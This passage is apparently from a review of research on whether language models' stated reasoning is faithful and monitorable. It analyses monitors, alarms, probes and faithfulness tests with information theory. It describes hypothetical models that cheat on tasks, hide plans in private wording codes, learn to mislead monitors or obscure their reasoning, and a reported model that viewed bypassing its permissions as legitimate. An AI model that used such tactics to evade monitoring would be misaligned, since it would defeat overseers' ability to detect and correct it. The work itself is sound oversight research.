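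The bit clearly affects the model's behavior. If every failure to help counts as a refusal, its channel capacity is 0.86 bits on safe prompts and 0.42 bits on unsafe ones. The capacity is lower on unsafe prompts because the model still refuses 39% of them when the bit is 1, almost as many as the original model did.

These remaining refusals show that the bit is not the only factor controlling whether the model helps or refuses, although Feng and colleagues describe it that way. The bit sits in a module with other bits that were meant to carry the meaning of the request, but their values are random in normal use, so the content of the request must reach the upper layers through a bypass. Some of the original model's tendency to refuse probably travels the same way. This helps safety by providing a partial backup if the bit is wrong.

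The experiment also measures the bit's accuracy separately from its influence. The classifier distinguished safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly on test data similar to its training data, but blocked about two thirds of the safe prompts in XSTest, including "How can I kill a Python process?" The new module also lowered the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 36% to 24%.

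### Monitors

Deleting a monitor that only reads a model's activations or text should not change what the model writes, so finding no change doesn't mean the monitor is faulty. It does matter whether the signal the monitor reads drives the model's behavior, and whether the monitor's alarm changes what happens next.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, studied the first question in Gemma 2 2B, a small model. For each prompt, they traced which internal features contributed to a probe's score and which to the next token. Removing features that mattered only for a toxicity probe lowered its score from 103 to 41 but never changed the next token. When they instead removed features that mattered only for the next token, the token changed every time and the score stayed almost the same. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features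 changed the token in 25% of cases.

The changed tokens are unsurprising because Palit and colleagues chose those features for their contribution to the token. The unchanged tokens are more informative, but a single token is a narrow test. A model reading a report that quotes an insult may represent the insult even if its next word doesn't depend on it. A monitor that reads this representation can still give useful warnings, but they are less secure because further training could change the model's behavior without changing the monitor's signal.

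Even a signal that influences behavior may add nothing to what an observer can learn from the text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this at Anthropic with odd behaviors of ordinary models. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

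For many such behaviors, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behavior. It always saw the transcript, and sometimes it could also make up to five queries with one of three tools that read the model's activations: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. They also didn't help predictors from OpenAI and Google, and they still didn't help after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used them.

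The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. For edits that did change the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment that Claude had to predict. Their result is therefore not evidence against steering or removal.

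It does matter for Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, which sometimes use such tools to say what a model believed, for example that it viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this belief is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without it, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an intervention confirms them. They also note that most of the behaviors they tested were simple, and that the tools may do better on more sophisticated ones. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models with artificially implanted quirks. In those tests, the activations often revealed the quirk through content that was absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary behavior is usually visible in the transcript.

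A randomized-alarm test can answer the second question, whether the alarm changes what happens next. In a simulated environment, the tester stages dangerous actions and lets a coin toss, instead of the monitor, decide whether the alarm sounds. Suppose that the system stops 97 of 100 dangerous actions with the alarm on and 4 of 100 with it off. The alarm then clearly works, and the information flow from alarm to outcome is 0.78 bits. If the numbers were 52 and 50, the alarm would have almost no effect, however accurate the monitor was. The coin toss is needed because a real alarm sounds on the most blatant cases, which the agent might abandon or another safeguard might stop anyway.

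The tester should keep observing the agent after the monitor first stops it. In OSGuard, for example, an alarm achieves little if the agent's revised action is just as dangerous. The test should also include harmless actions, to show how much useful work false alarms would prevent.

If people review the alarms, randomization can change the responses it is meant to measure. Reviewers who notice that half of all alarms are baseless will soon stop taking them seriously. The tester can reduce this problem by randomizing only a small share of cases and comparing outcomes within that share. In live use, a developer should not suppress real alarms for an experiment, but can add a few false ones at random. These false alarms show whether reviewers respond to alarms at all, but not whether they would stop a dangerous action that looks harmless.

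## What information theory says about stated reasoning

Written reasoning is much easier to test than an internal representation, because anyone who can run the model can give it different text to continue from. To test an internal representation, researchers have to change the model's activations.

### Why pasted text counts as an intervention

An ordinary language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Each token depends only on the text so far and on a fresh random draw. The activations behind earlier tokens add nothing, because the model would compute the same ones again from the same text. The output therefore has the same probabilities whether the model wrote the reasoning z itself or an experimenter pasted it in after the prompt:

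P(o | x, z) = P(o | x, do(z))

The output O depends only on the prompt X, the reasoning text Z and new random draws, so a hidden common cause can't create a false appearance of influence, as it could with other components. I(O;Z|X) therefore measures the influence of the reasoning text. In Ay and Polani's terms, it is the information flow from Z to O when the experimenter sets both the prompt and the reasoning text, using each text as often as the model would write it.

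Suppose a model judges a borderline request acceptable half the time and unacceptable the other half, and always acts on its conclusion. Then I(O;Z|X) is 1 bit, and an experimenter could control the outcome by pasting in reasoning that reaches one conclusion or the other.

The equation fails if the model carries relevant information outside the text. For example, a model might have a hidden memory that holds the result of a coin toss. It writes the result into its reasoning and later acts on it, but reads it from memory both times. I(O;Z|X) is again 1 bit, but replacing the result in the reasoning with its opposite doesn't change the model's action. Models that reason partly in their activations could behave like this, as could agents whose notes or tool results are missing from the transcript.

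A similar problem affects commercial models whose developers show only a summary of the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The model did not read the summary before answering, so any match between the summary and the answer is only a correlation.

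Anwar and colleagues extend their causal graph to include a hidden part of the reasoning, L. They prove that seeing L as well as the text can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 I(Y;L|X,Z)). In an ordinary Transformer, the prompt and the reasoning together determine every activation, so this limit is zero. Monitoring activations can still work better in practice, but only because the activations may hold the same information in a form that is easier to extract.

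I(O;Z|X) can be zero even when the model's answer depends on its reasoning. Suppose every chain of thought a model writes for 37 × 48 leads to 1,776. The output never varies, so I(O;Z|X) is zero, even if the model would get the answer wrong without reasoning. Anwar and colleagues remark that I(O;Z|X) is positive whenever a task requires the reasoning, but this holds only if the output varies with the reasoning the model actually writes. To find the influence in the multiplication example, an experimenter would have to remove the reasoning or replace it with reasoning the model would not write.

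### Text influence and meaning influence

A text can influence a model's output for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, cites experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed when meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, was added before the answer. The extra tokens apparently let the models do more computation.

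Consider three models that each cheat on half of their attempts at a programming task:

- One weighs the reasons for and against cheating, reaches a conclusion and acts on it.
- Another writes "I will cheat" or "I will not cheat" at random, adds some reasons that have no effect, and then obeys its opening sentence.
- The last always describes an honest solution, but begins with "First" when it is going to cheat and "To start" when it is not.

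I(O;Z|X) is 1 bit for all three models. The second model's reasoning serves only as a copy of the answer, and the third model's serves as a private code. When training pushed one of Anwar and colleagues' models to mislead a monitor, it developed something close to such a code but lost much of its accuracy.

If M is the meaning of the text, as a competent reader would understand it, the information splits into two parts:

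I(O;Z|X) = I(O;M|X) + I(O;Z|X,M)

The second part is the information that the wording gives about the output beyond what its meaning gives. It is 1 bit for the model that uses a private code and zero for the other two. The split therefore detects the code, but it cannot distinguish a model whose output depends on its reasons from one whose output depends only on a copied answer.

It can also miss a code. Suppose that the last model begins with "First" when it is going to cheat and still responds only to that word, but now also admits that it will cheat. The meaning then predicts the output perfectly, so the second part is zero. Intervening by pasting in a whole text can still leave the meaning and the wording confounded, just as the prompt and the detector were in earlier examples. To separate them, an experimenter has to write texts in which one changes without the other, for instance by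 rephrasing the reasoning or reversing one of its claims. Several common faithfulness tests do this in some form.

### How much the reasoning can help a monitor

Anwar and colleagues ask how much more accurately an ideal monitor can predict a property Y, such as "unsafe", when it reads the reasoning as well as the prompt. They call the improvement in accuracy the uplift, δ, and prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

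with the information in nats. The proof has three steps. Reading a particular chain of thought changes the monitor's probabilities for Y, and its best guess cannot become more reliable by more than the total change in those probabilities. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the total change to √(2D), where D is the KL divergence from the new probabilities to the old ones. The average of D over all prompts and chains of thought is I(Y;Z|X).

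Suppose that half of the outputs are unsafe, that the prompt gives no clue which, and that the reasoning lets an ideal monitor classify 90% of them correctly. The uplift is 40 percentage points. The information is 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats, which gives a limit of 86 points. This limit is loose because the proof counts both the increases and the decreases in the probabilities, which are always equal in total. Counting only the increases gives a limit of √(I(Y;Z|X)/2), which is 43 points in this example.

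The theorem is most useful when the information is small. At 0.01 nats, the published limit is 14 points and the tighter one is 7, for any monitor. Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a given accuracy requires. If the prompt leaves a full bit of uncertainty about Y, the reasoning must supply at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes more than three times as much additional information as going from 50% to 70%.

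However, accuracy is a poor measure for rare harms. Suppose that 1% of outputs are unsafe, that 2% of chains of thought contain a suspicious passage, and that 40% of those chains are followed by an unsafe output. A monitor that maximizes accuracy always guesses "safe", whether or not it sees the reasoning, so the uplift is zero. But a monitor that flagged every suspicious passage would catch 80% of the unsafe outputs. I(Y;Z|X) is 0.041 bits, half of the label's entropy, so in this example it reflects the value of the reasoning much better than the uplift does.

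A second result relates the property to the output as a whole:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The information the reasoning carries about the output is the sum of its information about Y and its information about everything else in the output. Suppose that a program either cheats or does not, and independently uses either a loop or recursion, with even odds for each. If the reasoning settles only whether to use a loop, it shares 1 bit with the output, but none of that bit is about cheating. Positive information between reasoning and output is therefore not sufficient for monitoring, though it is necessary, because I(Y;Z|X) cannot be positive if the total is zero.

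Both conclusions assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. This holds when Y is whether a program cheats, but not when Y is why a model failed. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to a given prompt, sometimes through incompetence and sometimes on purpose, and its reasoning reveals which. I(O;Z|X) is zero because the output never varies, yet a monitor can learn the cause of the failure from the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their graph may not apply when the aim is to monitor the computation or the model itself, as it is in much safety work.

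An ideal monitor that inspects the output is never less accurate than an ideal monitor that reads the reasoning, and its advantage is at most √(2 I(Y;O|X,Z)). The advantage can be large only if the reasoning leaves open choices that affect the property being monitored. For example, the reasoning may describe a recursive algorithm correctly, but the program may still crash because of how it passes a large matrix between calls. Broad plans are therefore easier to monitor from reasoning than details of execution.

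This ranking can reverse for real monitors. A sentence in the reasoning that describes a shortcut is easier to understand than the hundred lines of code that implement it. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the reasoning can contain more usable information than the output even though it contains less Shannon information.

### Two sources of monitor error

A real monitor has to do two things: predict from the reasoning what the model will output, and judge whether that output would be unsafe. Let q be its prediction of the output and v its judgment. Anwar and colleagues show that its accuracy falls short of the ideal monitor's by at most √(2ε), where

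ε ≤ average of D( P(O|X,Z) ‖ q(O|X,Z) ) + average of D( P(Y|X,O) ‖ v(Y|X,O) )

They call the first average the information gap and the second the elicitation error. A monitor that cannot read the "First" and "To start" code gives each output a probability of one half, even though the text determines which will follow, so its information gap is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Another monitor might correctly predict a program that merely hardcodes the expected answers, but give only a 20% chance that this counts as cheating. Its elicitation error in that case is log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats.

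The name "information gap" is slightly misleading, because it refers to the monitor's poor understanding of the model, not to information missing from the text. If the reasoning never hints at the cheating, even the ideal monitor fails, and neither the information gap nor the elicitation error increases. A monitor can therefore fail for three reasons, each with its own remedy. If the text lacks the information, the model has to write more informative reasoning. An information gap calls for a monitor that understands the model better, perhaps after training on its transcripts. Elicitation error calls for a more capable monitor, more time for it to think, or clearer instructions.

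Li and colleagues give an example of a failure of judgment. Three open models analyzed code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, so it did not need to predict anything. On 59 analyses from one model, it chose the right grade 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across all three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It accepted one analysis that claimed null characters hidden in a string would cause a memory overflow, although the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character.

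Two human graders who saw the same material agreed moderately well, so the task was difficult but feasible. Li and colleagues expect newer models to do better. That would reduce the elicitation error, but it would not show that the reasoning faithfully describes how the model reached its answer.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, which are not good at hiding their reasoning in a code. For a model that did use a code, they suggest using the same model as the monitor, since it can read its own code. The information gap is then zero by definition if q is the model's actual output distribution. But asking a model what it would do differs from running it, and a model that hides its reasoning may also answer dishonestly. It would be safer to let the model continue from the reasoning several times in a sandbox and have a different monitor judge the results.

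### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues start from the model's answer instead of a monitor's task. They require faithful reasoning to be sufficient (it determines the answer), complete (it captures all the information in the prompt that matters for the answer), and necessary (changing it would change the answer).

Sufficiency requires the entropy H(O|Z) to be low, and completeness requires the information I(X;O|Z) to be close to zero. Testing necessity requires an intervention. For example, a hint in the prompt might point to one of two answers at random, and the model might always follow it. If the reasoning is generic and never mentions the hint, H(O|Z) and I(X;O|Z) are both 1 bit, so the reasoning is neither sufficient nor complete. If the reasoning repeats the hint but the model takes its answer directly from the prompt, both values are zero even though the reasoning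 is unnecessary. A model that always gave the same answer would also meet the first two requirements, whatever reasoning it wrote.

Completeness conditions on the reasoning and asks what the prompt adds, while I(O;Z|X) does the reverse. Both come from splitting the same total:

I(X,Z;O) = I(Z;O) + I(X;O|Z) = I(X;O) + I(Z;O|X)

I(X;O|Z) can be positive for reasons that would not concern an overseer. For example, if the reasoning concludes "Paris" and the model must answer with a letter, the letter depends on the order of the options in the prompt. The prompt then adds information that the reasoning lacks.

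Jia and colleagues turn the three requirements into metrics that researchers can calculate for a single model and its transcripts:

| Property | Metric from probabilities | Metric from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Uncertainty of an outside model that predicts the answer from the reasoning alone (lower is better) | None |
| Completeness | KL-DE: divergence from the normal answer distribution to the one with the prompt hidden (lower is better) | Grad-DE: the prompt's share of total sensitivity (lower is better) |
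| Necessity | KL-Nec: divergence from the normal answer distribution to the one with the reasoning hidden (higher is better) | Grad-Nec: the reasoning's share of total sensitivity (higher is better) |

The sufficiency metric uses an outside model to read the reasoning because the model that wrote it might be able to decode a private code in it. The metric therefore measures the information usable by the outside model.

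For the two KL metrics, researchers hide part of the text by blocking attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer uses information from earlier tokens. Hiding the prompt blocks only the direct route from prompt to answer. The activations at the reasoning tokens can still carry information about the prompt that is not in the written reasoning, so a low KL-DE does not guarantee that the written reasoning is complete.

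KL-Nec is closely related to I(O;Z|X). If the model's normal outputs for a prompt have the distribution P(O|X), and its outputs with the reasoning hidden have the distribution R(O|X), then on average

KL-Nec = I(O;Z|X) + D( P(O|X) ‖ R(O|X) )

The second term lets KL-Nec detect reasoning that mutual information misses. Suppose the model always answers 37 × 48 correctly after reasoning, but only 10% of the time when the reasoning is blocked. I(O;Z|X) is still zero, but KL-Nec is log 10, or 2.3 nats. But the second term also includes any damage the blocking itself causes, as with ablation.

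The gradient metrics don't block anything. For each token, researchers calculate how strongly a tiny change in its internal representation would affect the answer's score. They add up these sensitivities over the prompt and over the reasoning. If the totals are 2 for the prompt, 6 for the reasoning and 2 for the answer's own tokens, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. Because these are sums, longer reasoning can raise Grad-Nec even if each of its tokens matters no more. A tiny change may also have no effect where a large one, such as reversing a conclusion, would change the answer.

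### A check against hinted questions

To validate the metrics, Jia and colleagues added hints to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. They used four language models to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The reasoning did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B but only 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so they treated Qwen as the more faithful model.

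The entropy metric and both gradient metrics ranked the two models in the same order, but KL-Nec incorrectly reversed that order. Hiding the reasoning changed Qwen's answer distribution less than DeepSeek's. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and unreliable on its own for judging which model is more faithful.

Another explanation is that KL-Nec was right about necessity and the validation tested a different property. The hint was in the prompt, so a model could mention it in its reasoning and still read it from the prompt when answering. Hiding the reasoning would then change little. Whether a model acknowledges a hint is mainly evidence about completeness, which Jia and colleagues treat as independent of necessity.

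The success of the other metrics is also weaker evidence than it seems. With only two models, a metric unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The differences were statistically significant, which makes it unlikely that they came from the choice of questions, but they may have come from other differences between the models, such as how long their reasoning is. Ranking ten or twenty models would be a much better test.

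KL-DE has a different problem when the model is almost certain of its answer. In a model trained to repair faulty code, KL-DE depended strongly on the entropy of the answer distribution, but it did not consistently rise or fall as entropy increased. Grad-DE changed more smoothly. Some dependence on entropy is expected from the way KL divergence is calculated. If hiding the prompt lowers the probability of one of two answers from 60% to 50%, the divergence is 0.02 nats. A drop from 99.9% to 89.9% is also 10 points, but the divergence is 0.10 nats. Training tends to make models more certain, so a rise in KL-DE during training may not mean that the model relies more on the bypass.

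Jia and colleagues therefore use the gradient metrics as their main measures and describe all the metrics as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests. They still find the KL metrics useful when a model's weights are unavailable, since an open model can read the transcript and stand in for the original. This is a reasonable proxy for measuring completeness but not necessity, because a stand-in that can solve the problem alone will not need the reasoning even if the original model did.

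### What oversight needs

Researchers disagree about whether oversight needs faithful reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring a model at run time depends mainly on monitorability, not faithfulness. OpenAI's researchers have built evaluations around the same idea. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), Fu, Li and colleagues adopt the OpenAI researchers' definition of monitorability as how reliably a monitor can infer the property of interest from the reasoning. They add that reasoning can be monitorable without faithfully explaining how the model reached its answer. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues call monitorability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy because it helps to catch misbehavior. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, that helps a monitor catch it whether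 or not writing it down contributed to the cheating.

Barez and colleagues set a higher standard for reasoning that people treat as an explanation. The reasoning has to be logically sound and include everything relevant, and the answer has to depend on it. They regard a claim in the reasoning as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. Their example is a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its stated reasoning includes the claim that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted that reasoning would look for a fault in detection when the fault was in classification.

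Barez and colleagues also consider the reply that unfaithful reasoning can be a useful proxy. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data but justify it with textbook medicine, which would help a doctor check the diagnosis. They accept that this is useful, but warn that it encourages too much trust and could hide systematic biases. They found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought already presented these chains as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine.

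The test of reversing a claim is too strict, though. If a model refuses a request both because it asks for malware and because the user has announced a plan to harm someone, reversing either reason alone doesn't change the refusal. By this test, both reasons would count as irrelevant, although the model may use both. This is the same mistake as removing one of two working monitors and concluding that it did nothing.

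According to Anwar and colleagues' theorem, when Y depends only on the prompt and output, reasoning that helps an ideal monitor must influence the output, since δ > 0 requires I(O;Z|X) > 0. This supports Barez and colleagues less than it first appears to, because reasoning that doesn't influence the output could still help a real monitor. The theorem's baseline is an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt and knows the model well enough to work out how the model is likely to respond, which no real monitor can do. If the prompt makes it certain that the model will cheat, a sentence announcing the cheating gives the ideal monitor no new information, but it may be the only warning a real monitor gets.

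Predictive reasoning is therefore enough to catch misbehavior, as long as it stays predictive. There is some reason to expect that it will if the reasoning also influences the answer. When the answer does not depend on the reasoning, training can make the reasoning look harmless without hurting the model's performance. Hiding a plan is harder if the model needs the reasoning to complete its task. Fu and colleagues cite a finding by Emmons and colleagues that models had more trouble evading monitors when they had to work through the task in writing. OpenAI has described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that this could stop being true if agents learn to reshape or obscure their reasoning when they know it is being monitored.

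A monitor's success is not evidence that the reasoning is faithful. In another study, Li and colleagues gave an open model questions along with a claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A monitor with access to the question, reasoning, model's answer and correct answer identified all 11 cases in which the model had changed its answer and all 11 in which it had not. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor may have gained no information from the reasoning.

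Prediction is a better test of faithfulness when the monitor has to predict what the model would do with a different prompt. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a predictor that sees the model's reasoning and answer for one prompt and predicts its answer to a similar one. The faithfulness score is based on how much the reasoning improves the predictor's accuracy. Reasoning that only repeats the original answer does not raise the score, because the predictor already has that answer. A high score does not show that the reasoning caused the answer, but reasoning that misstates what the model responds to should lead to wrong predictions.

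Monitorability scores also depend on what caused the model's behavior. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that it influenced the model. But the model might have behaved the same way without the hint. Suppose the hint raises the rate of a particular wrong answer from 20% to 40%, and the monitor reports the hint's influence in 60% of the wrong answers given with it. OpenAI's measure of sensitivity corrects for wrong answers that would have occurred anyway, and gives the monitor a score of 100%. Fu and colleagues prove that this score is only an upper limit on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor detects. In this example, the share could be as low as 20%, because most of the monitor's reports could concern answers that the hint did not cause.

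## How faithfulness tests of stated reasoning compare

In most tests of faithful reasoning, researchers change the reasoning or the prompt and observe the effect on the answer, without computing an information measure. The three properties that Jia and colleagues require of faithful reasoning (sufficiency, completeness and necessity) help to sort these tests.

The main test designs come from two 2023 studies. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples that biased them toward a particular answer. The models gave that answer but justified it on other grounds, never mentioning the examples. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the reasoning instead of the prompt.

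### Truncating, corrupting and rewording

Lanham and colleagues collected 100 chains of thought per question from a model with 175 billion parameters, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged four sentences. The researchers then altered them in four ways:

- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and let the original model continue from there.
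- They had a model that could not see the question reword the opening sentences, and again let the original model continue.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.

The first two tests measure how necessary the reasoning is to the answer. Truncating the reasoning changed about 44% of answers on a set of algebra problems, averaged over all the cutting points, but only 2% on easy science questions. Mistakes in the reasoning changed 52% and 7%, respectively. Reasoning can be necessary to a model's answers without making them much more accurate overall. On a set of logic questions, truncation changed 26% of answers, though reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point.

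The dots test whether the model needs the content of the text or only the extra computation that more tokens allow. They did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. The rewording test looks for a private code, which would be information in the wording beyond the meaning, or I(O;Z|X,M) in the notation of the previous section. Rewording barely changed accuracy. This is some evidence against a code, but not strong evidence, because the model wrote the rest of the chain itself and could have put a code back in. Lanham and colleagues chose not to reword whole chains because the last sentences almost always state the answer, and the model would have repeated it.

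They also found that on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters was more likely than the larger one to change its answer after reasoning. They concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully. A narrower reading is that models have less need to reason about questions they can already answer.

### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models at or near the frontier in early 2026 on up to six tasks. They removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and counted how often the answer changed. They also showed the model the question with just one sentence of the reasoning and counted how often it gave the original answer. They call this second measure sufficiency, but it differs from Jia and colleagues' property. The model still sees the question, so it may recover the answer without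 using the sentence.

| Model | Sentiment: answer changed by a deletion | Sentiment: answer recovered from one sentence | Math: answer changed by a deletion | Math: answer recovered from one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok 4 (reasoning) | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
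| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty distinguish three modes of chain-of-thought reasoning. In genuine reasoning, the chain of thought improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In scaffolding, it improves accuracy but no single step matters. In decoration, it doesn't improve accuracy and no single step matters. They conclude that genuine reasoning comes from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, as in o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

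Some of the numbers are hard to believe. The sentiment task has only two labels, so guessing would recover the original answer about half the time. A rate of 1.6% means that o4-mini nearly always gave the opposite label or, more plausibly, gave no answer that the scoring program could read. Kimi K2.5, the main example of scaffolding, has a similar problem, scoring 3% on sentiment without reasoning and 0% in each of three further prompt formats. Basu and Chakraborty take this as proof that the model cannot answer without reasoning, but guessing should still have been right about half the time.

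Redundancy is a more general problem, as it is with backup monitors. If a chain contains two arguments that are each enough for the answer, no single deletion changes the answer, so two arguments are enough to bring the rate of changed answers to zero. Basu and Chakraborty are therefore wrong to reply that GPT-5.4's rate of 0.1% would require an implausible 1,000 independent arguments. They reason that with k such arguments, a deletion could change the answer at most 1/k of the time.

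Their own experiment with invented tasks suggests that deleting reasoning steps changes fewer answers when the steps are redundant. When a review contained a single cue, deletions changed 3% of Claude Opus's answers, 8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 18% of GPT-OSS-120B's. When the cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", the rates rose to 35%, 28% and 30%. With conflicting cues, each step is more likely to hold information that the others lack.

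Deleting one step, sᵢ, corresponds to the conditional mutual information I(sᵢ;O|X, other steps), which leaves out any information that the other steps duplicate. If deletion rarely changes the output, the model can therefore do without any one step, but it may still need the reasoning as a whole.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure dependence on several steps together. They first identify the smallest set of earlier steps, σ, that logically supports the answer. They then split the information that the reasoning provides:

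I(O;Z|X) = I(O;σ|X) + I(O; other steps | X, σ)

They count the second term as unfaithful because it measures how much the answer depends on steps that do not appear to support it. For example, a model might derive its answer from a calculation but also be swayed by an earlier aside about what the user believes. If the terms were 0.6 and 0.3 bits, a third of the dependence would be unfaithful. They apply the same split to every intermediate step. Unfaithfulness in the answer was associated with greater uncertainty about it, but not consistently with wrong answers. The measure cannot detect when a model ignores its reasoning altogether, because both terms are then zero.

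### The format confound

Deleting one reasoning step usually leaves in place any sentence that states the answer. In Basu and Chakraborty's opening example, an 11-step diagnosis ends by naming the disease. A model that reads that last step can pick the matching option even if an earlier observation is missing.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) measured how much a line stating the final answer affects a model's accuracy when the worked solution is corrupted. He used school mathematics problems whose solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. On a different set of problems, where the early steps held the key values and the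 last steps did not state the answer, corrupting the early steps lowered accuracy by 77 points.

He also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and about 1% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

A corruption test can therefore find where the answer is stated rather than the reasoning that produced it. That reasoning may still have been useful when the model wrote it. When Garcia checked models partway through their reasoning, fewer than 5% of answers were already settled. A model may work through every step to reach an answer, then copy it from the last line when a tester asks for it.

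The results come from small models reading solutions mostly supplied with the benchmark. Larger models seem much better at rejecting a wrong final line, but a correct final line could still hide the effect of deleting an earlier step. As controls, Garcia recommends asking the question with no reasoning, checking where the answer appears in the text, and corrupting every position instead of a chosen few. Lanham and colleagues' mistake test avoids part of the problem because the model itself writes everything after the mistake, including the final answer.

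The confound also makes it hard to compare results about which steps matter. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues corrupted individual steps and measured the drop in the model's confidence. Steps beyond 70% to 85% of the chain had little effect, or a negative one. In Garcia's unaltered solutions, however, the last third mattered most. Such a difference could come from whether a chain ends with a stated answer.

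### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

*Reasoning Theater* combines truncation with two other ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. A probe reads the model's activations up to the cut, and a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text. The monitor can also report that the text does not yet indicate an answer. The paper tests DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science.

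On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the truncation test predicted the final answer well from the beginning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the average differences were 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

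Truncation tests whether the text after the cut is necessary for the answer, while the monitor tests whether an outside reader can infer the answer from the text before the cut. The probe tests only whether the answer can be extracted from the activations. That alone would not show that the remaining text had no effect on the answer, but truncation gave a similar result, which strengthens the case.

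The paper calls reasoning "performative" when the model has settled on an answer but keeps writing as though it had not. The term goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The monitor had instructions not to work out the answer itself, so it detects the answer late whenever a model states its conclusion last. A model that checks a likely answer would also look performative, even if the check occasionally changed its mind. But the paper finds that backtracking and sudden realizations occur almost only in responses where the probe's reading shifts substantially, so these passages seem to reflect real uncertainty.

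### Editing structured reasoning

Free-form reasoning is difficult to edit precisely because the experimenter rarely knows which answer should follow from the new text. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into a decision. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a list of true-or-false items, each worth a set number of points. If the experimenter flips one item, exactly one grade is correct for the new list. In the other tasks, the intermediate result is a set of answers to sub-questions, a query on a table, or a trace of a program's variables.

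The researchers tested 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Each model produced an intermediate result and a decision. They then edited the intermediate result and asked the model for the decision again. The table shows their figures averaged over the 12 models.

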